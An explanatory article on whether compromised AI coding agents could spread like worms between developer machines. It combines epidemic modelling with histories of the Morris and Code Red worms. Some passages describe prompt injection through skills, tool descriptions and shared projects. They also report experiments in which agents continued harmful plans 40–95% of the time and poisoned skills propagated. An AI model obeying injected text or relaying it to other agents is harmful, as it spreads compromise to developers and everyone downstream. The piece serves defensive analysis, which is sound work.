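# Could compromised AI agents spread like worms across developer machines?

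## What a computer worm is and how its spread is modelled

A computer worm is a program that copies itself to other machines without its author's help, and each new copy can spread in the same way. Early worms mostly broke in through flaws in the software that a machine exposes to a network. More recently, worms have targeted software developers' computers, which can be used to change programs that many other people run.

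A growing number of those computers also run a coding agent, an AI model that reads files, runs commands and installs software with the developer's permissions. A compromised agent is one that carries out an outsider's instructions because someone has altered its input, settings or software. If a compromised agent on one machine could compromise an agent on a second, which could then compromise one on a third, the result would be a worm. Judging whether this could happen, and how fast, requires knowing how developers' machines are set up and how epidemics are modelled mathematically. The mathematics used for diseases applies to computers with few changes.

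### Worms, viruses, botnets and common-source outbreaks

The usual definitions date from shortly after a worm spread across the internet in November 1988. Eugene Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident* defines a worm as a program that can run on its own and send a fully working version of itself to other machines. A virus adds itself to another program and does nothing until somebody runs that program. Reynolds's *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (1989) makes the same distinction and adds that a worm uses its host's resources to keep itself running.

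People disagreed about the word "worm" from the start. Two other analysts of the 1988 program, Eichin and Rochlis, called it a virus because they saw the internet as a whole, rather than each computer, as the infected host. Others wanted to keep "worm" for harmless programs, because researchers at Xerox had earlier built worms that did useful work across a network. Spafford rejected both positions and named the program for how it spread, since intent and effect are hard to judge.

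The traditional distinction between worms and viruses blurs in the cases that matter here. Malicious code in a shared software package cannot act until someone installs the package, much as a virus cannot act until its host program runs. Text that induces AI agents to pass it on cannot act until an agent reads it. Researchers call both of these worms, and the practical test is whether a victim's machine infected another machine without the author stepping in.

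A botnet is a network of infected machines that a criminal manages remotely, according to the *Botnet* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute. The term applies regardless of how the machines were infected. A worm can build a botnet, but so can an attacker who tricks each victim separately, and a worm can also spread with nobody controlling it.

It is harder to tell a worm from a common-source outbreak, in which many infections come from one origin and the victims infect nobody. The CDC, the US public health agency, teaches investigators to look at the curve of new cases over time. After a single contaminated meal, cases rise quickly to a peak and then tail off, with most occurring within one incubation period. If exposure continues for months, as it did with a batch of contaminated peanut butter in 2008 and 2009, the curve climbs gradually and may level off. An outbreak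 that passes from person to person tends to produce successively taller peaks about one incubation period apart. Real curves rarely fit these shapes exactly, so the shape is only a clue.

A poisoned software release usually infects many machines directly without spreading from one to another. Ten thousand developers may install it within an hour, but if the code only steals their files, all ten thousand infections are first-generation. The code is a worm if it uses one victim's machine to poison a second release, which then infects someone who never installed the first. Downloaders can't easily distinguish the two kinds of infection because both arrive from the same public store. To tell them apart, investigators have to find out who published the second release and whose login they used.

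### A developer's machine in 2026

Modern programs consist largely of other people's code. Developers download that code from a package registry, a public store such as npm for JavaScript, and each package may pull in dozens of others that the developer never chose. Some packages include an install script, which runs automatically on installation, so a stranger's code can run on the machine before anyone has opened the file that contains it.

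The same machine stores credentials (tokens and logins) for the service that hosts the developer's code, cloud accounts and, if the developer publishes packages, the package registry. Anyone who copies a publishing credential from the disk can release a new version of the package, and the registry will treat it as the real maintainer's. This lets them put code onto the machines of everyone who installs that package next.

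A coding agent can usually read and run whatever the developer can, although some developers confine it to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose changes do not reach the rest of the machine. Many agents can ask for approval before each command, but developers can turn these requests off, and they have a reason to if they want an agent to work unattended for hours.

Agents use add-ons as well as packages. A skill or plugin gives an agent new instructions or tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. These add-ons widen the range of text an agent reads, which exposes it to prompt injection, where an attacker plants text that the agent mistakes for an instruction. The text can be in a bug report, a web page or a tool's description. The attacker then needs no flaw in the operating system, because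 the agent already has permission to carry out the instruction.

Three routes could carry a compromise from one such machine to the next.

- Agents can install or instruct other agents. A compromised agent might install a second one, or leave text in a shared project that a colleague's agent later reads and obeys.
- Credentials open systems that several people use, so a token taken from one developer can alter code that reaches many others.
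- Automated tooling fetches and runs software with nobody looking. Package managers, update mechanisms and the build servers that assemble a company's programs all do this by design.

The routes can combine. Automated tooling may bring malicious code onto a machine, and a stolen credential may let it spread to others, with an agent involved at one step or neither. The code is a worm only if it goes on to spread from the machines it reaches. An agent that obeys a malicious text and deletes the developer's files has done damage but hasn't spread anything to another machine.

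Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, separately tested two parts of the first route, whether there is a path between agents and whether an agent will act on what it receives. To test the path, they started two environments with the default Docker settings of mini-SWE-agent, a small coding agent. Docker runs programs in separate containers. The two containers shared a network, although many people assume containers are isolated, and three freshly generated markers passed from one to the other. A different tool, Harbor, gave each project its own network, and there a direct read between containers failed. The test used no AI model and checked only whether information could cross between containers.

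Wu and colleagues tested agents' willingness to take harmful actions on 20 tasks where such an action was possible. The four main model set-ups took the harmful action in 0 to 5% of cases on ordinary versions of the tasks. The researchers then gave each agent an unfinished piece of work, written by a model with weakened safeguards, that ended just before the harmful step, and told it to continue. The agents took the step in 40 to 95% of cases, which was 5 to 45 percentage points more often than when they received the same harmful request directly. The test favoured the attacker, because the material was presented as the agent's own earlier work rather than as a message from a stranger, and no agent passed the plan on to another. Still, a very low rate of spontaneous misbehaviour is evidently a poor guide to what an agent does after exposure to such material.

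### Growth when nobody cleans up

The simplest epidemic model, SI, divides machines into susceptible and infected. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) used it in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* to describe a 2001 worm. In the model, N is the number of machines the worm could infect, i is the share of them already infected, and t is the time in hours. The transmission rate b is the number of new infections that one infected machine causes per hour while nearly all the others are still susceptible.

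Later on, many of the machines that the worm reaches already have it. If a share i is infected, only the fraction 1 − i of attempts lands on a fresh target, so each infected machine causes b(1 − i) new infections per hour. There are N·i infected machines doing this. Dividing the total by N gives the growth of the infected share:

di/dt = b·i(1 − i)

The left-hand side is the rate at which i changes. The solution is an S-shaped curve, called logistic:

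i(t) = e^(b(t − T)) / (1 + e^(b(t − T)))

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718, and T is the time at which half the machines are infected. Well before T, the curve is almost exactly exponential, with a doubling time of (ln 2)/b, or about 0.693/b. It flattens well after T because few uninfected machines remain.

If b = 0.5 per hour, an infected machine causes one new infection every two hours, and the number of infections doubles about every 1.4 hours. Starting from one machine in a population of 10,000, the worm takes about 9 hours to infect 1% of the machines, so anyone who starts watching at that point has only about 9 more hours before it reaches half. It passes 90% less than four and a half hours after that.

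Staniford and colleagues pointed out that a worm's speed depends on its transmission rate, not on how many machines there are. With 100,000 machines instead of 10,000, the same worm reaches the halfway point only 4.6 hours later. If the worm picks its targets at random, however, the number of machines affects its speed indirectly, because random attempts succeed more often when the vulnerable software is more common, which raises the transmission rate b.

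### Cleaning and the threshold at R = 1

Models that include the cleanup of infected machines go back to Kermack and McKendrick's 1927 work on disease. These models add a removal rate g, the chance per hour that an infected machine stops being infectious. Its inverse, 1/g, is the average time a machine stays infected. If machines stay infected for 8 hours on average, g is 1/8, or 0.125 per hour.

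What happens to a machine afterwards decides which model applies. In the SIR model it is removed for good. Draief, Massoulie and a co-author, in *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, take "removed" to mean cured and no longer susceptible, as when an owner installs a patch that closes the hole. Writing s for the susceptible share, the equations are:

ds/dt = −b·i·s

di/dt = b·i·s − g·i

The removed share is whatever remains, 1 − s − i. In the SIS model a cleaned machine goes straight back to being susceptible, so s is always 1 − i and one equation is enough:

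di/dt = b·i(1 − i) − g·i

If an owner resets a compromised agent without changing its settings or permissions, SIS fits better than SIR, because the same text could compromise the agent again. The same is true if a developer revokes a stolen token but stores the new one in the same place, where it could also be stolen.

Early on, when nearly every machine is susceptible, both models reduce to the same thing: the infected share grows like e^((b − g)t). It rises if b is larger than g and shrinks if b is smaller. The ratio of the two is the reproduction number,

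R = b/g

which is the number of new infections that one infected machine causes before somebody cleans it or cuts it off. Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues (2014), in *Epidemic processes in complex networks*, call R = 1 the epidemic threshold. Above it an outbreak can reach a sizeable share of the population. Below it each generation is on average smaller than the last, and the outbreak fades without anyone having to find every infected machine.

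The worm is the same in every row of this table, with b = 0.5 per hour, so the rows show how much its spread depends on the speed of cleaning.

| Average time to cleaning | g (per hour) | R | Early course | SIS resting level | Ever infected under SIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 0.125 | 4 | doubles every 1.8 hours | 75% | 98% |
| 2.5 hours | 0.4 | 1.25 | doubles every 6.9 hours | 20% | 37% |
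| 2 hours | 0.5 | 1 | no exponential growth | 0 | close to 0 |
| 1 hour | 1 | 0.5 | halves every 1.4 hours | 0 | close to 0 |

Setting the SIS equation to zero gives the resting level, where new infections and cleanings balance and the infected share is 1 − g/b, or 1 − 1/R. With R = 4, three quarters of the machines are infected at any given time, although no single machine stays infected for long. Under SIR, the infected share always returns to zero eventually. The last column gives the share z of machines infected at some point, calculated from z = 1 − e^(−Rz), which assumes a large population and very few infections at the start.

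Near the threshold, small improvements have disproportionately large effects. Cutting the average from 2.5 hours to 2 reduces the share of machines the worm infects from more than a third to almost none. Below the threshold, even a large release causes only a limited number of further infections. At R = 0.5, a hundred infected machines lead on average to a hundred more, counting all later generations, before the chain ends.

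The table assumes that machines are cleaned one by one. Often a single measure, such as removing a package from the registry, also stops further spread. The containment delay is the time from the first infection to that measure. With R = 4 and one machine infected at the start, about 43 machines are infected by the time of the measure if the delay is 10 hours, and about 1,800 if it is 20 hours.

R above 1 does not guarantee an outbreak. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues stress that infection is a matter of chance, and that an epidemic can die out by luck while few are infected. In the example with R = 4, the first machine has a 20% chance of being clean again before it infects another, and the whole chain of infections has a 25% chance of dying out. If the attacker starts from five machines, the chance that all the chains die out falls below 0.1%.

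Wu and colleagues express R for AI agents, in the simplest case, as the number of other sessions that a compromised agent session passes material to before it recovers, multiplied by the chance that a recipient adopts the harmful plan. The lowest adoption rate in their experiment was 40%. If that rate held for real messages, a compromised session would have to pass material to more than 2.5 others for R to exceed 1, the threshold for sustained spread. They do not estimate R because nobody has measured how many handoffs occur or how quickly sessions recover in a working system.

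*AgentWorm* (2026), an experiment with connected AI agents, includes an SIS projection in which each agent has five active peers per interaction cycle and operators clean 5% of the compromised agents per cycle. This gives an R between 21 and 32 and a resting level above 95%. The attack's success rate came from the experiment, but the 5% cleaning rate is an assumption, and the results depend heavily on it. In a second scenario, operators clean half of the compromised agents each cycle. Under the same formulas, R drops to between about 1.6 and 2.4, and the resting level to between a third and three fifths.

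A prediction of this type has already failed once. *EVOMAL* (2026) studies coding agents that write skills and store them for later use, so a poisoned skill can lead to more poisoned skills. It estimates a proxy for R from measurements that include how often an agent copies the malicious content into a new skill and how readily later tasks retrieve that skill. A model that copies the content very often can still have an estimate below 1 if its skills are too narrow to be retrieved. For one model, DS-V4, the estimate predicted a self-sustaining worm, but the chain of poisoned skills died out.

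### What the models assume

All these equations assume equal mixing, which means that an infected machine is as likely to infect one machine as another. This was reasonable for worms that tried internet addresses at random, but it fits developers poorly because they depend on particular packages and work with particular colleagues. A worm that compromises the maintainer of a package used by half the industry can reach far more machines than one that compromises a student who publishes nothing, so an average b would be inaccurate for both.

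Network models specify which machines can infect which, instead of assuming equal mixing. Kephart and White applied this approach to computer viruses in 1991. If every machine has k contacts and b is now the infection rate per contact, R becomes k·b/g. For irregular networks, Draief, Massoulie and a co-author replace k with the spectral radius, a single number computed from the whole pattern of connections. A small initial infection stays small if the cure rate divided by the infection rate is larger than the spectral radius. Well-connected machines raise this number, so a worm may spread even when the typical machine has few contacts.

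The equations also treat the infection rate b and the cleaning rate g as constant. Staniford and colleagues gave every infected machine the same b, whatever its processor or connection, and ignored patching during the outbreak. On developers' machines, b depends on working hours, because a package released on a Friday night gets fewer installations than one released on a Tuesday morning. The cleaning rate varies even more. It may stay close to zero for hours because nobody knows about the worm. When a registry then withdraws the package, b falls for everyone at once. The equations can let b and g change over time, but researchers then have to measure more quantities.

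The third assumption is that the population size, N, is known. For an agent worm, N would be the number of machines that run a susceptible agent with the right permissions and that the worm can reach by the particular route. No registry or vendor can get that number from its own records. Early growth can still be measured without N, since the doubling time depends only on counts of infected machines, but N is needed to calculate the share of machines infected or to say anything about saturation or a resting level.

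### Downloads, packages and machines

Even counting infections is not straightforward, because reports of attacks through package registries give whichever figure is available, such as the number of downloads. npm's *numeric precision matters* (2014) defines a download as one successful delivery of a package file. The figure therefore includes downloads by automated build servers, mirrors that copy the registry, and robots that fetch every package for analysis. A build server that starts afresh for each job may fetch the same package hundreds of times a day.

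Counting internet addresses is not a much better way to estimate how many people use npm. npm's *how many npm users are there* reported that 3.1 million addresses contacted the registry in March 2016, but warned that this was not a count of people. Some addresses belong to robots, which makes the count too high, while others are shared by thousands of users at a company or university, which makes it too low.

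The number of infected packages instead measures how many packages the stolen credentials could change. Suppose a worm infects the machine of one developer who can publish 30 packages, and poisons them all. A mirror copies each package once, and a company's build server fetches one of them 200 times. That makes 30 infected packages and 230 downloads, but only one infected machine, or two if the build server ran the malicious code.

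In the equations, i refers to machines and R to the infections that one machine passes to others. If the developer in this example was the only victim, R was at most 1, despite the figure of 30. For a worm that relies on stolen logins, it may make more sense to count publishing accounts than machines, because one account can be open on several computers. Wu and colleagues count agent sessions, and a single computer can run many of them, so their R cannot be used to measure spread between machines.

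## The Morris worm of 1988, which spread through trust between machines

The worm that prompted Spafford's and Reynolds's definitions appeared on the evening of 2 November 1988. Spafford's *A Failure to Learn from the Past* calls it the first major network-wide attack on computers. The internet then connected about 60,000 machines, most of them at universities, government laboratories and companies doing research. According to Reynolds, the worm could infect only VAX computers and Sun-3 workstations running version 4.2 or 4.3 of Berkeley Unix, an operating system popular with researchers. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, wrote the worm and was later convicted in a US court.

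Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, describe how they and their colleagues at MIT analyzed the program. According to mail logs, it was on one Cornell machine just after 5 pm Eastern time and on a second about two minutes later, though other investigators thought it had started at MIT. By midnight it had reached Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton, Maryland, Utah and an Army laboratory, according to Spafford's chronology. It deleted no files and sent no data out. *Computer Security* (1989), a report to Congress by the US General Accounting Office, describes the harm as lost computer and staff time.

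### Several ways in

Two of the worm's routes were ordinary software flaws. The first was a testing feature in the mail program that let a remote sender run commands on the machine. Many vendors shipped it switched on, and although several people had already told Berkeley about this setting, the next release still had it. The second flaw was in a small program that gave out information about a machine's users. It accepted more input than it had room for, and the worm used the excess to run its own code, though this worked only on the VAX machines.

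The worm also guessed passwords. Berkeley Unix kept everyone's encrypted passwords in a file that any user could read, so the worm could test its guesses without making failed login attempts. It tried variations on each user's name, then a built-in list of 432 words, then the machine's own spelling dictionary. Some sites reported that this broke more than half of their passwords. Once the worm had a password, it looked for other machines where the same person had an account and tried the password there, because people often used one password everywhere.

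The worm's last route was trust between machines, which it could use without exploiting a software bug or guessing a password. To save people from typing passwords repeatedly, Berkeley Unix let administrators and users list other machines whose users could log in without one. The worm read these lists to find likely targets and tried to log in to them. The listed machines did not necessarily trust the local one in return, but Spafford notes that the trust often ran both ways. When it did, the receiving machine accepted the worm's request as routine work by a trusted user. Eichin and Rochlis consider this a design flaw, because the system trusted the machine rather than the person. An account was therefore open to attack even when its owner had gone home.

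GAO points out that the trust lists were a convenience, "not a software hole", and that they let the worm spread quickly inside a local network once it had got into one computer. None of these accounts breaks down the infections by route, so the share that came through trust is unknown. Individual cases show how hard that route was to close. At MIT's Statistics Center, the worm got into one workstation through a guest account with a weak password and the account of a former staff member. It then spread to every machine in the centre, and the staff could not get rid of it because the machines kept reinfecting one another.

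Guessed passwords and trust lists are the routes that matter most for shared credentials today. A vendor can fix a software flaw for everyone with one patch, and the two flaws of 1988 were fixed long ago. But keeping every machine patched doesn't prevent the misuse of a valid login, whether it is a trusted account at MIT in 1988 or a stolen publishing credential today.

### How the worm gave itself away

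Morris evidently wanted to keep copies from accumulating on the same machine. Each new copy checked for one already running there, and if it found one, the two randomly selected which should quit. This method failed for several reasons.

One copy in seven skipped the check and never quit. Spafford guesses that this was a precaution against defenders, who might have run a fake copy to make the real ones quit. At that rate, a machine infected 70 times would end up with about ten permanent copies. Even a copy selected to quit kept running until it had done a good part of its password guessing. If several copies arrived within a few seconds of one another, most failed to register with the check, which could then no longer stop them. The check also had a time limit, which copies on a busy machine often missed, so the more overloaded a machine was, the less likely its copies were to quit.

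The worm's search for new machines made this worse. Spafford (1988), in *The Internet Worm Program*, found that when a copy could not infect anything further away, it tried to infect machines on its own local network on every pass through its main loop. He writes that with many copies doing this at once, the number on a local network could grow exponentially.

Administrators measured the worm's effect as load, the number of processes waiting for the processor. A machine that linked a site to the wider network normally had a load below 10 outside working hours. At Utah the load reached 100 within about an hour of infection, and Princeton's main computer crashed after its load reached 68.

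The equations in the previous section count a machine as either infected or not, so ten copies on one machine add only one to the total. The extra copies do affect the transmission rate, however. Eichin and Rochlis think a machine with several copies spread the worm faster, perhaps in proportion to their number, because each copy picked its targets in a different order. That would have raised the rate through the evening, until the machines became too slow to do anything.

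The overload is also why people noticed the worm. Eichin and Rochlis call the faulty check critical to the worm's "failure", because it led to the counterattack. Experts told GAO that a slightly improved version could have stayed undetected for weeks. The worm was therefore contained quickly in large part because of a programming mistake, and defenders can't count on the next worm's author making it.

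### Two days of fixes

Researchers at Berkeley, MIT and Purdue did most of the analysis, and government staff played a small part. The times below come from Spafford, who reconstructed them mainly from mail and public postings and warns that some are approximate.

| Eastern time | Hours since release | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Wed 2 Nov, 17:00 | 0 | The worm starts at Cornell |
| 23:40 | 7 | Berkeley identifies two of its routes |
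| Thu 3 Nov, 02:38 | 10 | A warning from Berkeley goes to a public mailing list |
| 05:54 | 13 | Berkeley sends out a first fix, for the mail program |
| 11:30 | 19 | The Defense Department closes the mail links between its two main networks |
| 14:50 | 22 | Purdue finds that machines with the mail fix are infected again |
| 19:19 | 26 | Berkeley sends fixes for both flaws, which arrive corrupted |
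| 21:20 | 28 | Purdue publishes a simple block that stops new infections |
| Fri 4 Nov, 17:20 | 48 | Berkeley sends its final fixes |

When Purdue discovered on Thursday afternoon that fixing the mail program was not enough, people at Berkeley and MIT had known this for more than 12 hours, but nobody had announced it. In the epidemic models, a machine with only the mail fix fits the SIS case, because it became susceptible again after it was cleaned. Protecting it for good required fixes for all the routes, or a measure that worked regardless of route.

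Two measures of the second kind were available before most sites had a complete set of patches. The worm had to assemble itself on each new machine using the standard tools that programmers use to build software. Berkeley sent out its first fix just before 6 on Thursday morning, and the same message suggested temporarily renaming those tools. This inconvenienced local programmers but stopped the worm however it arrived, including by the route that the Berkeley researchers had not yet found. Purdue's block also worked at the assembly stage.

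Researchers took most of Thursday to work out the second software flaw, largely because messages were delayed or lost. A Berkeley researcher understood it shortly after 8 in the morning, but his colleagues did not read his mail for more than 12 hours. Two people at Purdue worked it out at 6 pm, but a mail error kept their explanation from leaving the building. An hour later someone at MIT recreated the attack and telephoned Berkeley, but posted nothing. A description from the University of Rochester finally reached the main mailing list at 7:37 pm.

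All of them could have read about this flaw before dawn. At 3:34 am Andy Sudduth, a friend of Morris's at Harvard, had posted an anonymous warning with three steps for stopping the worm, one of which dealt with the flaw. But according to the routing record that Eichin and Rochlis print, the message reached their machines at 5:59 on Saturday morning, about 50 hours after he sent it.

The delay came partly from overloaded computers and partly from sites that had cut themselves off. Eichin and Rochlis distinguish between sites that disconnected completely and sites that only shut down their mail. Disconnecting completely stopped the worm from getting in or out, but the site lost its network access. Shutting down only mail left a site open to the worm's other routes and closed the channel through which the fixes were coming. Because sites passed mail along for one another, these shutdowns also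 cut off mail to sites that hadn't shut theirs down. Shutdowns at the big relay machines held up critical messages by as much as 20 hours. Spafford's warning, sent at 8:18 on Thursday morning, reached Maryland at 9 that evening.

MIT and Berkeley stayed connected and exchanged their reconstructions of the program over the network while it was still under attack. This supports Eichin and Rochlis's view that connection helped the defence, although they belonged to one of the best-equipped groups in the country. A small site without a Unix expert had less to gain from staying online. Los Alamos was larger but also had no Unix expert on site. It received conflicting advice and had trouble telling which fix was reliable. Nobody measured how many infections the disconnections prevented.

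Most sites were rid of the worm by Friday evening, and by the following Tuesday most machines were back on the network. But network monitors recorded attempts by surviving copies until early December. GAO heard that several vendors had still not supplied patches after more than a month, and that some sites had stayed offline for almost as long.

### Where the figure of 6,000 came from

Nearly every retelling says that the worm infected about 6,000 computers. The figure came from a Boston television crew's interview with two MIT staff members on the Thursday evening. They said that the internet had 60,000 computers and estimated that 10% of MIT's 2,000 had been infected. The 60,000 came from a presentation at a technical meeting the month before. Eichin and Rochlis, who were there when the number originated, called the 10% "a pure guess". Journalists multiplied the two, and while some explained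 the calculation, others reported that the worm had hit at least 6,000 machines.

Even if the guess was right for MIT, there was no reason to apply it to other sites. The worm attacked machines at the University of Pennsylvania 210 times in 12 hours and infected none. At one centre of the research institute SRI, staff shut down more than 120 machines and found a third to a half of them infected. The infection rate at any site depended on how many Suns and VAXes it had and how its staff had set them up.

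Other estimates are lower. A Harvard researcher who questioned people across the internet told GAO that the true figure was probably between 1,000 and 3,000. Spafford writes that the worm affected less than 5% of machines, which would be under 3,000. GAO found no official count, partly because it was nobody's job to collect one. The evidence doesn't narrow the total much beyond a range of 1,000 to 6,000. Without a more precise total or hourly counts of infections, it isn't possible to estimate the worm's transmission rate or R with any confidence.

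People dropped caveats as they repeated the figure. GAO's full report explains the doubts, its executive summary says that the worm "reportedly" infected up to 6,000 computers, and its web abstract omits "reportedly". A summary from the US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs gives 6,200 computers and $96 million in disruption and repairs, and gets the year of the worm wrong. The Harvard researcher estimated the cost at between $100,000 and $10 million.

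### The first emergency response team

On 8 November, officials and researchers met near Baltimore to review the attack. They agreed that people had stopped the worm through informal contacts, by phoning and writing to those they already knew. Many others had not known whom to tell. The participants asked for a central place to report such problems and get solutions. The meeting's record, *Post Mortem of 3 November Attack*, refers to tools for a "quick response team".

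DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, then founded the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. GAO dates this to mid-November, but Spafford says a separate break-in on 29 November, so soon after the worm, prompted the decision. CERT began with a five-person coordination centre and more than 100 specialists it could call on. It could recommend measures but not impose them. Spafford worried that it covered only some of the connected networks, and that rival teams on the others might be slow to share what they knew.

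### How much of the trust was left in 2006

SSH, an encrypted system for remote login, later replaced the tools that the Morris worm had abused. Users can log in with a key, a file that replaces a typed password and that they can protect with a passphrase. SSH also remembers every machine a user has connected to, so that it can recognise an impostor. *Inoculating SSH Against Address Harvesting* (Schechter, Jung and colleagues, 2006) points out that these records could guide an intruder much as the trust lists had guided the worm. In 2004 a single human attacker had used them to move from one institution to the next, through universities, companies and military sites. The paper examines how far an automated attack could go.

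They asked users and administrators to run a script that collected the records in anonymised form. The data covered 2,477 accounts on 173 machines, with connections to 12,035 different addresses. About 60% of the links between a machine and an address were to nearby parts of the network, and about 30% were to distant networks. Of the 447 keys the script found, 276 (61.7%) had no passphrase, so anyone who could read the file could use the key. The accounts with an unprotected key held records of 36% of the addresses.

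Connections were very unevenly distributed. The 5% of users whose records listed the most addresses accounted for more than 75% of the addresses. Four machines had over 100 users and 1,000 addresses each, and seem to have been gateways that people used to log in to other systems. Models that assume every machine is equally likely to connect to every other describe this network poorly.

Schechter and colleagues then traced how far an attacker could get by following the records from machine to machine. From a typical starting point, more than 100 machines were within two steps and about 2,000 within three. This assumes the attacker can use a flaw in SSH to break into each machine along the way. An attacker with only stolen keys would get less far, since a machine that somebody once connected to might no longer accept their key. But the researchers could follow a trail only through the 173 machines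 in their sample, so the real network probably offered many more paths. The study did not measure how fast an attack would spread, and its participants were volunteers.

The researchers also proposed storing the addresses in scrambled form, so that SSH can check whether it knows a machine but an intruder can't simply read the list. The developers of OpenSSH, a free version of SSH, adopted this defence, as did one of the two main commercial vendors. An intruder facing a scrambled list has to search for targets by trial and error, which is slow and easy to notice. But scrambling doesn't protect the keys themselves, and the same addresses may still appear in log and configuration files.

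## Code Red in 2001, whose growth fits an epidemic curve

Nobody kept an hourly count of the machines the Morris worm infected, so its transmission rate is unknown. When the Code Red worm spread across the internet on 19 July 2001, researchers recorded its infection attempts almost minute by minute. The SI model, in which infected machines stay infected, fits the first part of that record well but fits the last few hours badly, for reasons that are harder to determine.

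Code Red attacked IIS, Microsoft's web server program, through a flaw that the security company eEye made public on 18 June. Microsoft's bulletin announcing the patch, *Unchecked Buffer in Index Server ISAPI Extension Could Enable Web Server Compromise* (2001), has the same date, which would have given administrators a month to install it. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and claffy, dates the patch to 26 June, which would still have given administrators more than three weeks.

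The worm did little to the machines themselves. It defaced some web pages and stayed only in memory, so a restart removed it. But a restarted machine was still vulnerable, and infection attempts were so frequent that many machines were infected while their owners were installing the patch. *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* (Moore and Shannon, 2001) reports that the worm even infected Microsoft's update server. The outbreak ended at midnight UTC (8 pm in New York), when the worm was programmed to stop spreading and attack the White House website.

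### How researchers counted the infections

Moore and Shannon worked at CAIDA, an internet measurement centre in San Diego. They could monitor a block containing one in every 256 internet addresses, almost all of them unused. People have no reason to contact an unused address, but Code Red picked addresses at random, so about one in 256 of its probes arrived there. An infected machine sent roughly 11 probes a second, so one would have reached the block about every 23 seconds. The researchers counted a machine as infected once it had probed two unused addresses, in this block or on two smaller networks at the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory.

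By this count the worm infected 359,104 machines in less than 14 hours, and more than 2,000 a minute at its peak. The total is a lower bound, because the monitors recorded only a sample of the probes. The peak is less certain, because a filter on a campus router cut off the main monitor at 16:30 UTC, about when infections peaked. The filter was meant to relieve congestion the worm was causing. The researchers then had to rely on sampled records and the Berkeley data, so nobody knows how long the rate of 2,000 a minute lasted.

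About 44% of the infected machines were in the United States, 11% in South Korea and 5% in China. Although the worm attacked web server software, few of the victims seem to have been working web servers. From the network names of machines active in early August, Moore and colleagues could identify 21% as home or small-business connections and only 0.5% as web servers. More than half had no name to classify. The number of active machines rose sharply around 8 am local time and fell as offices closed. The researchers suspect many were office computers whose users didn't know they were running a web server, and so had no reason to look for a patch.

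### Why random scanning gives an S-shaped curve

A version of Code Red released about a week earlier had spread slowly because of a programming mistake. Each copy chose its targets with a random number generator, but all copies started the generator from the same values and so worked through the same lists of addresses. New copies mostly tried machines that earlier copies had already tried, so the worm's growth was linear, as Staniford and colleagues explain. The version of 19 July was almost identical, except that each copy started from a different value. Each new copy therefore searched a different sequence of addresses, and growth became exponential.

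For a worm of this kind, the transmission rate b can be estimated from how it searches:

b = attempts per hour × vulnerable machines / all addresses

Code Red ran 99 searches at once. According to Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, each search waited up to 21 seconds for an answer. Most addresses never answer, so an infected machine made at least 4.7 attempts a second, or about 17,000 an hour. The internet had about 4.3 billion possible addresses. If 360,000 of them belonged to vulnerable machines, one attempt in 12,000 succeeded, and b was about 1.4 per hour, or somewhat more if some addresses answered sooner. (The 11 probes a second in the San Diego data would give a higher figure, but they probably include repeats, because computers resend a connection request that gets no answer.)

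This rate applies only while infected machines are rare. Later, more attempts reach machines that already have the worm, so growth slows and the number of infections follows the SI model's S-shaped curve. The model's assumption of equal mixing also roughly holds, since a copy in Ohio is as likely to try a machine in Seoul as one in the next room.

### A doubling time of 23 minutes, or 37

Staniford and colleagues fitted the SI curve to hourly counts of probes arriving at the Chemical Abstracts Service in Ohio. They used probe counts because these are proportional to the number of machines infected at that moment. The number of different addresses seen lags behind because a newly infected machine takes a while to try any particular site. Fitting the curve by eye, they got b = 1.8 per hour, with half the machines infected shortly before 16:00 UTC. Moore and colleagues' separate data gave a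 similar curve, with b = 1.6 and the halfway point at 16:00.

With b = 1.8, the early doubling time is 0.693/1.8 = 0.385 hours, or 23 minutes. Rearranging the logistic solution as ln(i/(1 − i)) = b(t − T) gives the time from 1% to 99% infected. The left-hand side rises from −4.6 to 4.6 over that range, so the time is 9.2/1.8 = 5.1 hours. An administrator who heard about the worm when it had infected 1% of vulnerable machines would have had about five hours before it infected nearly all of them.

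The Ohio counts appear in Staniford's *Code-Red* (2001), the message that first proposed the model, which he posted to a security mailing list within hours of the outbreak. The table subtracts the roughly 13,500 probes an hour that the site was already getting before the worm arrived. The doubling times are calculated from one hour to the next.

| Hour starting (UTC) | Probes counted | Above background | Doubling time |
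|---|---|---|---|
| 13:00 | 16,819 | 3,300 | |
| 14:00 | 36,589 | 23,100 | 21 minutes |
| 15:00 | 116,083 | 102,600 | 28 minutes |
| 16:00 | 295,348 | 281,800 | 41 minutes |
| 17:00 | 466,542 | 453,000 | 88 minutes |
| 18:00 | 520,973 | 507,500 | 6 hours |
| 19:00 | 513,513 | 500,000 | no growth |
| 20:00 | 513,894 | 500,400 | no growth |

*Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives a different doubling time for Code Red, 37 minutes, when comparing it with a worm about a hundred times faster, but does not show how the figure was derived. It may be an average that includes some of the slower hours in the table. A likelier explanation is that it is 1/b rather than the doubling time. With b = 1.6, an infected machine takes on average 37.5 minutes to infect another. The number of infected machines doubles sooner, in about 26 minutes, because newly infected machines start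 infecting others before the 37.5 minutes are up. The speeds of two worms can be compared only if both figures measure the same thing.

### Where the simple model overshoots

The SI model implies that Code Red had infected almost every vulnerable machine by about 19:00 UTC, and that the number infected then stayed at that level. But probes at the two networks that Zou and colleagues examined fell steadily from 20:00 until midnight. Their "two-factor" model adds two reasons a worm might slow down. People patch, clean or disconnect machines, and the worm's traffic congests the network.

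In the notation used for the SIR model, with j for the share of machines infected at any time so far, their equations are:

ds/dt = −b(t)·i·s − m·s·j

di/dt = b(t)·i·s − g·i

b(t) = b₀(1 − i)³

The term g·i represents ordinary cleaning of infected machines. The term m·s·j represents people protecting machines that the worm has not reached. It starts near zero, because at first nobody has heard of the worm, and grows with the number of victims. To represent congestion, the last equation lowers the transmission rate b from its starting value b₀ as more machines are infected. Under this model, only about 60% of the vulnerable online machines are infected by 19:00. The number of machines still infectious then peaks and declines, which matches the fall in probes.

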